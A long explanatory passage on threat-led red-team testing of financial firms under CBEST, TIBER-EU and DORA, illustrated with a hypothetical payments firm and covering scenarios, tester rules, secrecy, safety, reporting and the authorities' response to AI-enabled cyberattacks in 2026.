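CBEST participants should always analyse and discuss attacks by malicious insiders and attacks through suppliers. For an insider scenario, the testers and the control group might agree to use a real employee's profile and a working company laptop, with the access rights such a person would have. The Bank values these scenarios because they test internal network controls, which may be weaker than those at the edge. The ECB's guidance on the report includes several questions about how attackers could use a firm's suppliers, but has no matching instruction on insiders.

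Testers can't carry out some probable attacks in full. The Bank's examples include physical attacks and distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers overwhelm a system with traffic from many computers. For a destructive attack, the testers may get into position to do damage and stop there. The Bank admits that this has less impact than a full test and suggests that firms explore such scenarios separately.

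### One scenario at Halden Payments

Halden's authority approves the scope in September 2027, and the intelligence provider starts work. It finds that several employees in the disputes department describe their jobs in detail online, and that one of their work passwords has leaked. It then ranks four groups of attackers:

1. A criminal group that steals from payment companies by changing the bank details of their customers.
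2. A state-backed group that recently stopped a payment processor in a nearby country.
3. A criminal group that sells card data.
4. A small fraud ring that would love to rob Halden but has never managed anything more advanced than deceptive emails.

The provider proposes six scenarios, two for each function in scope. The control team lead selects three, none involving the fraud ring: diverted payouts (integrity), a stoppage of the payment engine (availability) and the theft of cardholder records (confidentiality).

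In the payout scenario, the highest-ranked group wants to redirect shops' money just before a holiday weekend, when fewer people are watching. The flag, which Halden set during scoping, is to change the bank account on file for a dummy shop. The technical standards require the testers' plan to have at least three phases: getting in, moving through the systems, and carrying out the objective before getting out.

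| Phase | What the testers imitate | Why the provider expects it | What Halden could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | The group deceives someone in the disputes department and takes over a work account | It entered two other payment companies through customer-facing staff | Whether employees report the approach, and whether anyone notices the unusual login |
| Through | It studies how refunds work, then gains the access it needs to reach the payout system | It usually watches a company for weeks before it steals anything | Whether the blue team notices a disputes account behaving strangely |
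| Out | It changes the dummy shop's bank details, then withdraws | Its earlier thefts ended with changed bank details | Whether a second person has to approve the change, and whether an alarm goes off |

The test manager asks what will happen if the disputes staff don't fall for the deception. The control team agrees to have an ordinary disputes account ready as a leg-up, so that Halden can still learn about the other two phases.

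In the UK, the participants would also have to discuss whether a disputes employee might help the group willingly. An insider version of the scenario would begin with that employee's normal access and focus more on the approval of bank details.

### Whether the method misses new attacks

One objection to building scenarios this way is that it relies on past attacks. A technique enters a catalogue such as ATT&CK only after somebody has used it and somebody else has noticed. The evidence is also skewed towards attackers who get caught, so a very careful espionage group may have no profile at all.

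The ECB tells providers not to base scenarios on historical data alone. They should also consider where a group will go next, how quickly it adapts and how well it understands financial systems. This helps providers predict gradual changes in a group's methods, but a method that nobody has tried is much harder to predict. For example, if a group has robbed three payment companies through their suppliers, providers can easily foresee a fourth robbery through a different kind of supplier.

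The forward-looking scenario, called "scenario X" in TIBER-EU, is meant for that. It can involve an invented attacker and methods no one has seen yet, but it must fit the firm and rest on expected developments. Some of its details can stay open until the attack begins. If the firm hasn't planned one, the test manager, control team and testers can agree to turn an ordinary scenario into a scenario X during the attack, for example because the known methods aren't working.

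Scenario X is only a partial answer because it is optional, a test can have only one, and its quality depends on its designers' foresight. But if tests could include more of these scenarios, providers could invent almost any attack without evidence, and firms could dismiss the findings as far-fetched.

A better reply to the objection is that a new method often changes only part of an attack. A group that discovered an unknown flaw in Halden's remote-access software could skip deceiving the disputes staff, but it would still have to find the payout system and change the bank details without setting off an alarm. The testers can imitate such an attack by starting with access that the control team gives them. They would learn a lot about whether Halden could withstand an attack that used the flaw, though nothing about the flaw itself.

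That reply is weaker if the whole attack becomes faster. A blue team that would catch an intruder within two weeks can pass a test against a patient group but still fail against one that finishes in an afternoon. In 2026, financial authorities began to worry about attackers who could use AI to move this quickly.

### What financial authorities said about AI in 2026

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave a limited number of organisations, mostly in the US, access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Irish Times' *ECB summons banks to urge them to fix flaws exposed* (2026), the company said Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

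In the first official UK response, on 22 April, a group co-chaired by the Bank of England and the industry body UK Finance said the financial sector was "prepared for these developments", according to CNA's *UK financial sector prepared for Mythos and others, says BoE co-chaired group*. In May, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a sharper joint warning that frontier models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster, at greater scale and at lower cost. They added that firms that had underinvested in basic security would probably become more exposed.

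The ECB concentrated on speed. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its supervisory board, told the Financial Times that attackers might now need only 30 minutes to work out from a software patch which flaw it fixes. Banks therefore had to install patches much faster than normal. Euro area banks couldn't use Mythos, but Elderson said this was "not an excuse for inaction".

On 7 July, the ECB gave the banks it supervises until 31 October to submit plans for dealing with AI-enabled threats, and postponed a separate IT survey to free up resources. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called the ECB's warning sensible but said his own approach was "not about issuing edicts", CNA reported in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*.

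For scenario design, it matters whether AI gives attackers new methods or makes the old ones cheaper. Most of the authorities emphasised cost, speed and scale:

- The International Monetary Fund (IMF) argued in a 2026 note that the main concern for financial stability lies less in new types of attack, and described how AI speeds up the discovery of vulnerabilities.
- The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, estimated that an attack using one of the cheaper models could cost as little as $50 to $100.
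- In November, Wendelborn (2026), in *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*, an article published by the ECB, warned that AI could favour attackers by making attacks cheaper and faster while defence became more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026).

If they are right, the method's ranking of attackers is at least as weak as its catalogue of techniques. Providers judge a group's capability largely by what it has done before, and AI could let a group do things it has never managed. The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for risks to the whole financial system, makes this point in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). It expects AI to lower the threshold for being a qualified threat to a financial firm, and so to enlarge the pool of potential attackers.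 It also warns of new exploits that leave no signs defenders would recognise, so the objection about new methods still stands.

At Halden, the small fraud ring should probably move up the ranking. Its intent was always strong, and it may now be able to rent or buy the skill it lacked. Halden could also add a scenario X in which an attacker exploits a flaw within hours of the patch appearing. Since the testers can't wait for a suitable patch, the control team would give them the access such a flaw might provide, and the testers would then move as fast as they could. If criminals were doing this routinely by 2027, Halden could treat it as an ordinary scenario instead of a scenario X.

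There is no public sign that the authorities changed the rules on scenarios in response to Mythos. According to Linklaters' *UK FCA tells firms to prepare for vulnerability wave*, neither the FCA's latest review nor the similar guidance from EU supervisors introduced new rules or expectations. The authorities may not have needed to change the scenario rules, since the technical standards already require every threat intelligence report to analyse technological trends. Some tests may well have featured attackers using AI, but the reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many did.

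The clearest change is to the Bank of England's 2027 operational resilience stress test, which will include threats from frontier AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test is separate from CBEST and examines how financial institutions would respond to a serious cyber incident and the resulting disruption.

The ESRB also published three hypothetical scenarios, each with attackers, motives and targets, much like a threat intelligence report. They describe the consequences for the financial system rather than a path through one firm's computers, so testers couldn't use them directly. In the mildest scenario, criminals use AI to steal from smaller banks, crypto-asset companies and other firms with relatively weak security. The EU's thresholds don't cover crypto-asset companies, but an authority can still require one to have a threat-led test after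 assessing its importance and its technology risks.

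## Who may attack, and how a test on live systems is kept secret and safe

To carry out these scenarios, a firm has to let people break into the systems that move its customers' money. Careless testers could crash those systems, and dishonest ones could steal from them. The firm would also learn little from the test if its defenders knew about the attack in advance.

### How testers qualify

UK firms choose from companies that the Bank of England has accredited for CBEST. These companies must also belong to the industry body CREST, follow its codes of conduct and employ people who have passed its exams. There is one exam for managers of threat intelligence teams, one for specialists in attack techniques, and one for managers of simulated attacks, who must be able to control the risks to live systems as well as run a penetration test. Certified people sign off all the major work.

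Even an accredited company could breach the Computer Misuse Act, the UK's law against hacking, by attacking without permission. The testers must therefore make sure they have permission to attack the systems in scope. A CBEST test can't go beyond the procurement stage until the firm has confirmed to the regulator that the right contracts are in place.

The European Commission didn't create an accreditation scheme in the technical standards. It set minimum requirements instead, which the firm's control team has to check for each test:

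| Requirement | Threat intelligence provider | External testers |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest team | A manager and one other person | A manager and two other people |
| Manager's experience | 5 years in threat intelligence | 5 years in penetration testing and red teaming |
| Experience of the others | 2 years | 2 years each |
| References from earlier assignments | 3 | 5 |
| Earlier assignments of the team members, combined | 3 | 5 |

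Both providers must hand over CVs and certificates, and carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. One company may do both jobs, but its intelligence staff must work separately from the testers and not report to them. Otherwise the testers could steer the intelligence report towards attacks they are good at.

The intelligence staff also can't help defend the firm during the test, because they would then have an interest in its defences looking good. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) bars testers who work for a company that is defending the firm at the time. A company that sold the firm security services in the past may take part only if both can show that the conflict of interest has ended.

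The ECB doesn't recommend particular certificates for testers, because the certificates available change over time and vary between markets. It suggests that control teams look into how people earn each certificate. Some exams involve practical work in a lab, while others are multiple choice, and candidates can sometimes find the answers online. Control teams should also talk to the testers to find out what they know.

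This is sensible advice, since five years of experience is easy to check but doesn't prove much about skill. However, a control team that hires testers once every three years won't get much practice at judging them. The UK leaves more of that work to specialists who do it regularly. As a safeguard, the EU requires the control team to show its evidence to the test manager before signing a contract, and the team can't sign if the authority thinks the provider doesn't qualify.

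### When qualified providers are scarce

Testers need about 18 weeks for each threat-led test, including the planning, the attack and up to four weeks for their report. A team that works on one test at a time can therefore finish fewer than three a year. The ECB also strongly recommends that firms change providers for every test to get a fresh view of their defences, which further narrows each firm's choice of provider.

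The European Commission expected that some firms would be unable to hire anyone who met all the criteria. In exceptional circumstances, a firm may use a provider that falls short on one or more of them. The firm must show that qualified providers weren't available, and take and record measures to reduce the extra risk. The authority can still block the contract.

This surprisingly broad exception covers the insurance requirement and the separation between intelligence staff and testers, as well as the years of experience. If a manager has only four years of experience, the firm could ask for a more senior colleague to supervise. A substitute for insurance is much harder to think of when the testers could break a payment system. The exception doesn't cover the list of forbidden actions or the rules on cleaning up afterwards, so both still apply to an underqualified team.

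Under TIBER-EU, testers can also get help from specialists outside their team, such as a programmer who knows one old type of system. The ECB requires only a background check for these specialists and prior consultation with the test manager and the control team lead. This seems a better way to get rare skills than lowering the standard for the whole team.

### Testers from inside the firm

CBEST requires UK firms to hire an independent testing company rather than use their own staff. DORA requires significant banks to use external testers for every test. Other firms may use internal testers if the authority approves, but every third test must be external. Tests normally take place every three years, so a firm could go nine years between external tests.

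A team that mixes employees with outsiders counts as internal, so a firm can't meet the requirement to use external testers by adding one consultant. An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom must have worked for the firm, or for a technology company in its group, for the previous 12 months. This prevents a firm from hiring testers just before the test and calling them internal. Moving skilled people to the test must also not weaken the firm's everyday defences.

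The ECB is stricter about internal testers than the law requires. TIBER-EU permits them only in exceptional circumstances, partly because they already know what the firm's monitoring can detect. A real attacker would have to find that out and might set off an alarm while doing so. Internal testers may also be so used to the firm's systems that they overlook weaknesses an outsider would notice. The test could therefore make the firm look weaker than it is in some places and stronger in others.

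An internal tester may also hesitate to embarrass a colleague who could one day be their boss. The ECB recommends that an experienced outside manager join the internal team, although the test would still count as internal.

### Reporting each other for manipulation

In a CBEST test, the firm and its providers have a duty to report each other. If a provider manipulates the process or the results, the firm must report this to CREST, which investigates. The firm must also alert the regulators if it suspects a provider is giving important work to unqualified staff.

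Providers report to the regulator. Besides leaving weak systems out of scope, the Bank of England gives these examples of what a firm might do:

- tell system owners or security staff about the test
- manipulate the final reports
- put undue pressure on the provider to present a positive outcome.

Under CBEST, testers must report a suspicion that the bank's monitoring team has been warned about the test, even if they can't prove it. For example, if the head of operations told the team to be especially careful in March, the testers might notice analysts responding within minutes, even at night, but they would struggle to prove that somebody had warned them.

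The technical standards contain no such duty. EU authorities rely more on the test manager, who receives the testers' weekly reports and, under TIBER-EU, should be able to contact the providers directly. According to the ECB, a test manager who sees a strong indication of foul play by anyone involved can invalidate the test. EU providers therefore have someone to report concerns to, but UK providers are under more pressure to speak up, because a provider that stays silent has failed in its own duties.

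### Keeping the defenders unaware

Security staff who knew about a test would probably be more alert than usual, so the firm would not learn how they normally behave. The European Commission therefore limits knowledge of the test to the control team, the management body, the two providers and the authority. The control team must consult the test managers before it involves any member of the blue team.

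All the regimes use code names, which make a stray email or document less revealing. The ECB recommends using the code name even inside the providers' companies while they prepare their offers. The cybersecurity community is small, so somebody at a testing company may well know one of the firm's defenders.

Preparations can also reveal a test. If the testers might need an employee account later, someone has to create it, and a colleague might wonder why. The ECB expects the control team to plan how to provide such help without raising an alarm. CBEST also includes assessments of how well the firm uses threat intelligence and responds to attacks. The providers carry these out after the test attack, because they involve interviews that would draw attention to the test if held earlier.

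Secrecy can make a test less safe, because the people who best understand a fragile system are often the ones who would notice an attack on it. In the UK, the control group usually includes only one expert for each system in the test. Halden Payments could do the same for its old payout system. One administrator would join the control team and explain what might crash the system, while the others carried on as normal. Halden would not learn how that administrator responds to an attack, but this matters much less than avoiding a night without payouts.

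### When the defenders notice the attack

The attack phase of Halden's test begins on 15 November 2027 and can't end before 7 February 2028, because it must last at least 12 weeks. The testers may run their three scenarios at the same time or one after another. Halden can't end the phase alone, because the control team, both providers and the test managers must agree on when it ends.

In the third week, an analyst sees a login to a disputes account from an unusual place and blocks the account. This is a useful result for Halden, and the test can continue. As long as the blue team thinks it is dealing with criminals, Halden can watch how it investigates, and the testers can look for another way in. The control team proposes how to continue in secret, and the test managers must approve the plan.

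It would be more awkward if the analyst traced the login to the testing company. The control team could tell the analyst about the test and ask them to keep quiet, provided the test managers agreed first. If the news had already spread through the blue team, the remaining weeks would reveal much less about Halden's normal defences. The ECB warns that a significant bank can lose its attestation over a breach of secrecy.

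Defenders can also do damage. If Halden's blue team believed that criminals had reached the payment engine, it might shut the engine down, leaving thousands of shops unable to take card payments. The European Commission requires control teams to consider this risk before the test. Halden's control team must therefore be ready to step in, even if that means revealing the test.

### Leg-ups

When testers get stuck at a point where a patient criminal group would eventually have succeeded, the control team can give them a "leg-up". This may be information, such as how a system works, or access, such as an account or a connection to the internal network.

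The attack plan must describe the possible leg-ups and the deadlines for providing them, and the control team and the test managers must approve any additions. CBEST has a similar procedure called de-chaining. The plan sets out when the testers may ask for help, the regulator agrees to the step, and the testers record it in their report.

Suppose Halden's plan gives the testers four weeks to get in. The analyst has blocked their first account, and nobody else in the disputes department falls for the deception. At the end of the fourth week, the control team gives the testers the ordinary disputes account it had ready. They reach the payout system in the eighth week and change the bank details of the dummy shop.

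Halden should treat these as two separate findings. The first is that its staff kept a skilled team out for four weeks, although a patient criminal group might have kept trying for much longer. The second is that an intruder with an ordinary account could redirect a shop's money within another four weeks. The test doesn't show how likely a real group is to get such an account. But the help the testers received is not a reason to dismiss the second finding, since a criminal could get the same account from a dishonest employee.

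The ECB advises against giving testers direct access to a flag or switching off security controls for them. If Halden had handed over an administrator's password for the payout system, it would not have learned whether the blue team could spot an intruder on the way there. *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, a guide from the security company mnemonic, recommends giving the smallest possible leg-up and keeping rigorous records. Halden could, for example, start by telling the testers how its helpdesk checks a caller's identity.

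Deciding when to help is harder. A leg-up in the second week would leave Halden's outer defences largely untested, whereas one in the eleventh would leave hardly any time for the rest of the attack. mnemonic complains that TIBER-EU and its national versions often don't explain when or how to use leg-ups. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) leaves this to the plan for each test, which makes sense because attacks differ. But a firm could protect its result by deliberately helping too late. Agreed deadlines make that harder, because the test manager can see when the control team has missed one.

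### Continuing with the defenders' help

Sometimes a test can't continue in secret at all. As a last resort, the authority can let the firm finish it as a limited purple-teaming exercise, separate from the one that follows every EU test. The European Commission describes three forms it can take:

- In "catch-and-release", the defenders detect the testers, who then resume the attack.
- In "war gaming", the participants work through a more complex scenario to test strategic decisions.
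- In a "collaborative proof-of-concept", they check together whether a particular security measure or technique works.

Time spent on this exercise counts towards the 12-week minimum, and the technical standards set no limit on its length. A test could therefore meet the minimum after only a few weeks of secret attack. The rule is reasonable, because the alternative might be to abandon a test that has already taken months of work. But readers of the results need to know how much of the attack was secret, and the firm must describe any purple teaming during this phase in its summary report.

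### Preventing damage

The European Commission warns that testers working on live systems could cause a crash or an outage, damage critical systems, or lose, alter or disclose data. The control team must assess these risks before the attack, including the possible effects on other firms and on financial stability, and keep reviewing them. It must also consider what the providers might do with sensitive information and whether the firm could fully restore its systems afterwards. If the authority finds the assessment or the safety measures inadequate, the control team must revise them.

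Under the technical standards, the providers must not:

- destroy equipment without authorisation
- change information or systems in an uncontrolled way
- intentionally compromise the continuity of a critical or important function
- include systems outside the scope without authorisation
- disclose the results without authorisation.

Under these bans, testers can still change the dummy shop's bank details, because the participants have agreed on that change and can reverse it. The ban on disrupting critical functions covers only intentional disruption, so a tester who accidentally crashes the payout system hasn't necessarily violated the ban. This is one reason the insurance has to cover negligence.

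The ECB also wants contracts to forbid blackmail, threats and bribery. This makes the test less realistic, since criminals do all of these things, but frightening an employee for an exercise would be indefensible. An insider scenario partly makes up for this by giving the testers the access that a bribed employee would have, though Halden would still not learn how many of its staff would accept a bribe.

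For similar reasons, the testers can show that they could stop the payment engine, but not how well staff would cope if it stopped. The ECB suggests that firms could include business continuity exercises in the purple teaming at the end of the test, which would at least let Halden rehearse its response.

### Who can stop a test

The regimes agree that a firm must be able to stop the attack quickly if something goes wrong, but they differ over whether the control team needs to speak to anyone first. In the UK, the control group can order a temporary halt at any time if it is worried about damage to a system or disruption to an important service. Under the technical standards, the control team lead may suspend a test in exceptional circumstances that put data, assets or services at risk.

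The ECB says that a significant bank's control team pauses a test "in agreement with" the test manager. The technical standards, which take precedence, don't require this agreement. If a bank's payment system were failing at night, waiting to reach the test manager would make little sense.

The agreement does have a purpose, though, because without it a firm could use a safety concern as an excuse to stop testers who were about to reach an embarrassing flag. A good compromise would be for the firm to stop the attack at once and then explain its reasons to the test manager, who could press for the attack to resume.

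Testers might also come across a real intruder in the firm's systems, which the ECB treats as grounds for suspending the test. The control team would then need to know which suspicious activity came from the testers. This is easier if the testers have logged everything they did, as TIBER-EU requires. If the testers find a critical vulnerability, the firm can repair it during the test, in close consultation with the test manager.

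### Cleaning up

By the end of the attack, the testers may know dozens of passwords and have programs hidden on several computers. A criminal who found these could use them. The European Commission therefore requires the testers and the intelligence provider to delete stolen passwords and keys securely, and to tell the firm which accounts they compromised. The testers must also remove their malware and back doors (hidden ways into a system) and switch off the channels they used to control their tools from outside.

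The same list includes "scope and date kill switches". The technical standards don't define these, but they are presumably controls that stop a tool from working outside the agreed systems or after an agreed date. They would have to be in place before the attack starts. If the testers forgot to remove a program from one of Halden's laptops, a date switch would at least stop it from running the following summer.

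If Halden backs up a server while a tester's program is on it and restores that backup a year later, the program comes back too. The testers must therefore have procedures for restorations that might bring back their tools.

The two sets of EU rules differ slightly on when the clean-up should happen. The technical standards place it at the end of testing, whereas the ECB would prefer it to wait until the testers and defenders have replayed the attack and finished purple teaming, which can be up to ten weeks after the attack ends. The delay lets the blue team examine the testers' tools in place. But a firm that leaves a working back door in its payment systems for ten weeks is taking an unnecessary risk. It could deactivate the most dangerous tools straight away and leave harmless traces for the replay.

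Accidents during a test may be hard to find in the paperwork. The technical standards list what the test reports and the attestation must contain, but neither list has a separate item for damage the testers caused. An accident might appear as a deviation from the plan, or under the safety measures taken. A separate item would make it easier for authorities to compare tests and work out which methods are too dangerous for live systems.

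### AI tools in the testers' hands

The technical standards don't mention AI tools, so testers who use them must follow the general rules. The attack plan must list the techniques the testers may and may not use, so the control team and the authority can decide in advance whether to allow, for example, an AI agent (a program that chooses and carries out a series of actions by itself).

An AI agent could act so quickly that it enters a system outside the test's scope and changes something there before anybody notices. Weekly reports would be far too slow to prevent this, and an emergency halt depends on a person seeing the problem. Technical limits that block the agent from systems outside the scope would be more reliable. The people in charge would still need the required years of experience, but a manager who has spent five years on manual attacks may not know how an AI agent tends to go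 wrong.

Confidentiality is another problem. The ECB suggests that contracts require providers to use information only for the purpose they received it for, and to share it only with people who need it. A tester who pasted stolen passwords into another company's AI model would give them to a business the firm might never have checked. The testers could avoid this by running a model on their own computers, or the firm could approve the AI company in advance.

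Some firms might prefer to ban these tools. That would be safer, but if criminals use AI, the testers would attack more slowly than the groups they are supposed to imitate.

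## What supervisors approve, what is reported and what the attestation says

An EU authority has a formal role at more than a dozen points in a test, including the attack plan, in which the participants can allow or ban an AI agent. UK regulators have fewer formal powers and do more of their work in meetings. Both EU and UK authorities receive detailed reports after the attack. Only the EU regimes end with an attestation, which does not cover how well the firm's defences performed.

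### From informing to approving

The rules use several words for the authority's role in a decision, and its power depends on which word they use. Suppose Halden Payments writes a document and sends it to its test manager.

- If Halden only has to inform the authority, it can carry on without waiting for a reply.
- If it has to consult the authority, it must hear the comments first, but the decision is still its own.
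- If it needs a non-objection, it can go ahead unless the authority raises a problem.
- If it needs validation or approval, it has to wait until the authority agrees.

Validation and approval mean much the same thing. The European Commission attaches nearly identical conditions to both, requiring that the document be complete and allow an effective test. The ECB lists the same step for the scope document as "validation" in its general framework and as "approval" in its guide for significant banks.

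The ECB uses "non-objection" for the firm's risk assessment and its contracts with providers. The technical standards don't use the word, but they work in a similar way. The firm chooses and the authority can reject the choice, so the authority never has to pick the testers.

### Where the authorities act

The table covers a test from start to finish. The left column of powers comes from the technical standards, and the right column comes from the Bank of England's guide, including the responsibility matrix at its end.

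| Step | EU authority under DORA | UK regulator under CBEST |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation documents | Validates them | Can ask to see the firm's project document |
| Control team | Validates its members and any changes | Gives its views on the members and must approve any changes |
| Internal testers | Approves or refuses their use | Doesn't permit them |
| Scope | Approves it, as does the firm's management body | Agrees it with the control group, and the firm's sponsor signs it |
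| Risk assessment | Comments, and can require changes | Receives the testers' risk plan |
| Providers | Checks the evidence and can block a contract | Gives its views on the choice, from a list of accredited companies |
| Scenarios and intelligence report | Comments on the scenarios, then approves the report | Comments on the reports, which can't become final without its changes |
| Attack plan | Approves it, as does the control team | Comments on the draft and receives the final plan |
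| Changes to the plan and extra leg-ups | Approves them, as does the control team | Agrees to leg-ups and discusses changes to scenarios |
| Continuing after detection | Validates the firm's proposal, including any limited purple teaming | Must hear at once about a breach of secrecy |
| End of the attack | Must agree, as must the control team and both providers | Reviews afterwards whether the test covered the scope |
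| Testers' and defenders' reports | Checks that they contain the required information | Discusses the testers' draft at a workshop |
| Summary report | Approves it | Receives the testers' final report instead |
| Remediation plan | Receives it | Comments on the draft and agrees the final version |
| Attestation | Issues it, or declines to | Issues none |

To avoid overburdening authorities, the European Commission tried to limit their approvals to documents and decisions that directly affect the test. The list is still long, and the standards set no deadline for the authority to give any of these approvals. Halden had six months to submit its scope document, but if the authority then took three months to read it, Halden would have to wait.

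CBEST's matrix shows who does the work at each step (responsible), who answers for it (accountable), whom the firm must consult and whom it must inform. The sponsor, a senior executive at the firm, is accountable for almost every step. The regulator is accountable only for deciding that the firm should have a test and for sending the letter.

The matrix makes UK regulators look weaker than they are. For example, it lists the regulator as a party to inform when the control group accepts the intelligence reports. But those reports can't become final without the regulator's feedback, which gives it something close to a veto.

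The regimes differ more substantially over the attack plan. UK regulators see a draft at the validation workshop and can criticise it, but the firm accepts the final version, so it is fairly clear that the firm answers for an accident. An EU authority approves the plan, and might therefore approve a step that later crashes a payment system. The ECB addresses this by holding the bank's management body, not the test manager, accountable for the safe conduct of the test, but a bank whose payment system crashed would probably still cite the approval.

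### Halden's reports and deadlines

Halden's testers carry out the last step in their plan on 31 January 2028. They have reached the flags for payouts and the payment engine, but not the one for cardholder records. Everyone would be happy to stop, but the attack began on 15 November, only 11 weeks earlier, so the phase stays open until 7 February. The testers spend the extra week looking for another way to the cardholder records but don't find one.

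| Date in 2028 | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | The attack phase ends, and the control team lead tells the blue team about the test | At least 12 weeks after the start |
| 6 March | Deadline for the testers' report | 4 weeks after the end of the attack |
| 17 April | Deadline for the defenders' report, the replay and the purple teaming | 10 weeks after the end of the attack |
| 2 May | The authority confirms that both reports contain the required information | No deadline |
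| 27 June | Deadline for the summary report and the remediation plan | 8 weeks after the authority's notice |
| July | The authority approves the summary and issues the attestation | No deadline |

The testers' report covers their successes and their failures, including flags they didn't reach, attack paths they couldn't complete and techniques that didn't work. It also lists every leg-up and every departure from the plan. The testers must assess how serious each weakness is, explain the root cause of each successful attack and recommend repairs in order of priority.

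The defenders then go through the same attack step by step, listing what they detected and the matching log entries. They also give their own view of the root causes, which may differ from the testers'. For example, if the testers blame a careless employee, the defenders may know that the employee was doing the work of three people.

Three things are due by 17 April, the ten-week deadline. The European Commission wants everyone to have both reports before the replay starts, and the ECB places the purple teaming after the replay. If Halden's testers take their full four weeks, the blue team can't take all of the remaining six, because that would leave no time for the replay and purple teaming.

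During the replay, Halden discovers that the payout system logged the change to the dummy shop's bank details, but nobody had set an alarm for it. This is much cheaper to fix than a system that keeps no record. The testers also explain what they could have done with more time. Purple teaming can revisit, including on live systems, scenarios that the testers couldn't complete during the attack, so they work with the defenders on the cardholder records.

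All the participants then give each other feedback on the test, although the test manager may choose not to. The feedback goes into the summary report, along with the scenarios, the flags, the leg-ups, the defenders' detections and the main weaknesses. Because the report includes leg-ups, a supervisor who reads Halden's summary can see that the testers reached the payout system from an account that Halden gave them.

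It is not entirely clear who has to submit the summary. The copy of DORA published by Springlex (2022) requires the firm "and, where applicable, the external testers" to submit it, whereas the technical standards mention only the firm. DORA's wording seems better, because a firm would find it harder to play down a finding if the testers also had to put their names to the summary.

In the UK, the testers generally deliver a draft report within two weeks of finishing. The regulator then holds a review workshop, where the testers show how far they got in each scenario and give an opinion on what real attackers could have achieved with more time and resources. If the firm's control group thinks the draft is inaccurate, it can discuss this with the regulator before the testers write the final version. The firm therefore can't settle the dispute privately with the testers it is paying.

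### Assessments the firm can't vet

The firm has less control over CBEST's two capability assessments. One covers how the firm uses threat intelligence, and the other covers how it detects and responds to attacks.

For the first assessment, the firm scores itself against a list of indicators and collects evidence for each score. A certified manager from the intelligence company then challenges the scores, drawing on experience of similar firms, and the two sides agree a final version. The detection assessment broadly follows the same process, and the testers also interview the security staff and incident responders.

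The Bank of England insists that the assessment is not self-certification. The results go to the regulator without any vetting by the firm. The rule makes sense because regulators use the assessments to understand the whole financial sector as well as the individual firm. If banks could make their results look better before submitting them, comparisons between banks would partly reflect how well each had done so.

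Under the rule, the firm can't quietly change a score after the meeting where it is agreed, but the scores aren't fully independent. The firm pays the company that assesses it, and a persuasive security chief could talk the assessor into a higher score at that meeting.

### What firms may remove from the reports

A regulator that kept full attack reports on every large bank would be an attractive target for criminals. UK firms therefore remove personal information and technical details, such as email addresses, server names and configurations, before they send a report to the regulator. In the EU, the test manager can ask for versions without sensitive information. The European Commission defines sensitive information as personal data, intellectual property, confidential business data and anything an attacker could readily use against the firm's systems, if a leak of it could harm the firm.

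Halden can safely replace the name of its payout server with "system A", because the authority doesn't need the name. It should still report that one employee could change a shop's bank details without a second person's approval. That information would be useful to a thief, but the authority needs it to judge the repairs.

Firms could use redaction to hide embarrassing findings. The Bank of England has drafted contract clauses that require firms to make sure reports are not "unnecessarily redacted" and to give the regulator, on request, every draft as well as the final documents. A regulator who suspected that a finding had been softened between versions could compare them.

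### The remediation plan

Under the technical standards, a firm's remediation plan must cover every finding from the test. For the missing approval, Halden might write:

- **Shortcoming:** an employee who handles disputes can change a shop's bank details alone.
- **Root cause:** years ago, Halden gave disputes staff broad rights in the payout system so that they could issue refunds quickly.
- **Measures:** require a second approval by the end of July 2028, add an alarm by September, and remove the unnecessary rights by December.
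- **Responsible:** the head of payouts.
- **Risk of doing nothing:** a thief could redirect a shop's money over a holiday weekend.
- **Risk of the repair:** a change to such old software could make it crash.

The root cause is the most valuable part, because if Halden only added a second approval for bank details, disputes staff would still have other rights in the payout system that they don't need and an intruder could exploit.

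The EU documents are inconsistent on whether the authority has to approve this plan. The technical standards require Halden to submit it but don't mention approval. The ECB framework's description of the attestation implies that the authority has approved both the summary and the plan, but the framework's responsibility matrix includes an approval step only for the summary. Read strictly, the law would let a firm receive its attestation with a weak plan, and its supervisors would have to demand a better one afterwards.

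UK regulators review the firm's draft repair plan at a workshop and agree revisions with the firm. They then follow the repairs for six to twelve months or longer, and the firm must formally confirm when it has completed each one. The Bank of England also wants firms to apply the lessons to areas the test didn't cover. According to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report*, the regulators have since called for risk managers and internal auditors to oversee the repairs too.

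### Why no firm passes or fails

The Bank of England and the ECB both say that a firm cannot pass or fail one of these tests. The ECB sees the test as a way for the firm to learn its strengths and weaknesses, and describes the result as a snapshot rather than a comprehensive assessment.

A pass mark would also be hard to set, because the tests are tailored to each firm and a flag at one bank may be much harder to reach than a flag at another. Suppose the testers at one bank imitate a state-backed group, receive two leg-ups and reach all three flags. At a second bank of the same size, less experienced testers imitate a gang of card thieves and reach none. The second bank would pass, even though it might easily be the weaker of the two.

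Firms can already influence the scope, the scenarios and the choice of testers. If the result decided whether they passed, they would also have far more reason to choose an easy target and a mediocre team. A firm that gains nothing from a clean result has no such reason to avoid hiring the best attackers it can find.

The drawback is that a customer can't find out whether a bank withstood its last test, and even an authority can't easily rank the banks it oversees. UK regulators get some help from the scores in their capability assessments, but the reports the EU requires contain no comparable scores.

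An EU firm can still fail by not following the procedure. The authority can withhold the attestation if the firm breaks secrecy or hires unqualified testers without permission.

### What the attestation records

Annex VIII of the technical standards lists what an attestation must contain:

- the dates of the test and the length of the attack phase in calendar days
- the critical or important functions in scope, and any of these that the testers didn't test
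- the other financial firms and the technology suppliers that took part
- whether the firm used internal testers, and whether it used the exception for providers that don't meet all the requirements
- the other authorities involved and their roles
- the documents that the authority examined.

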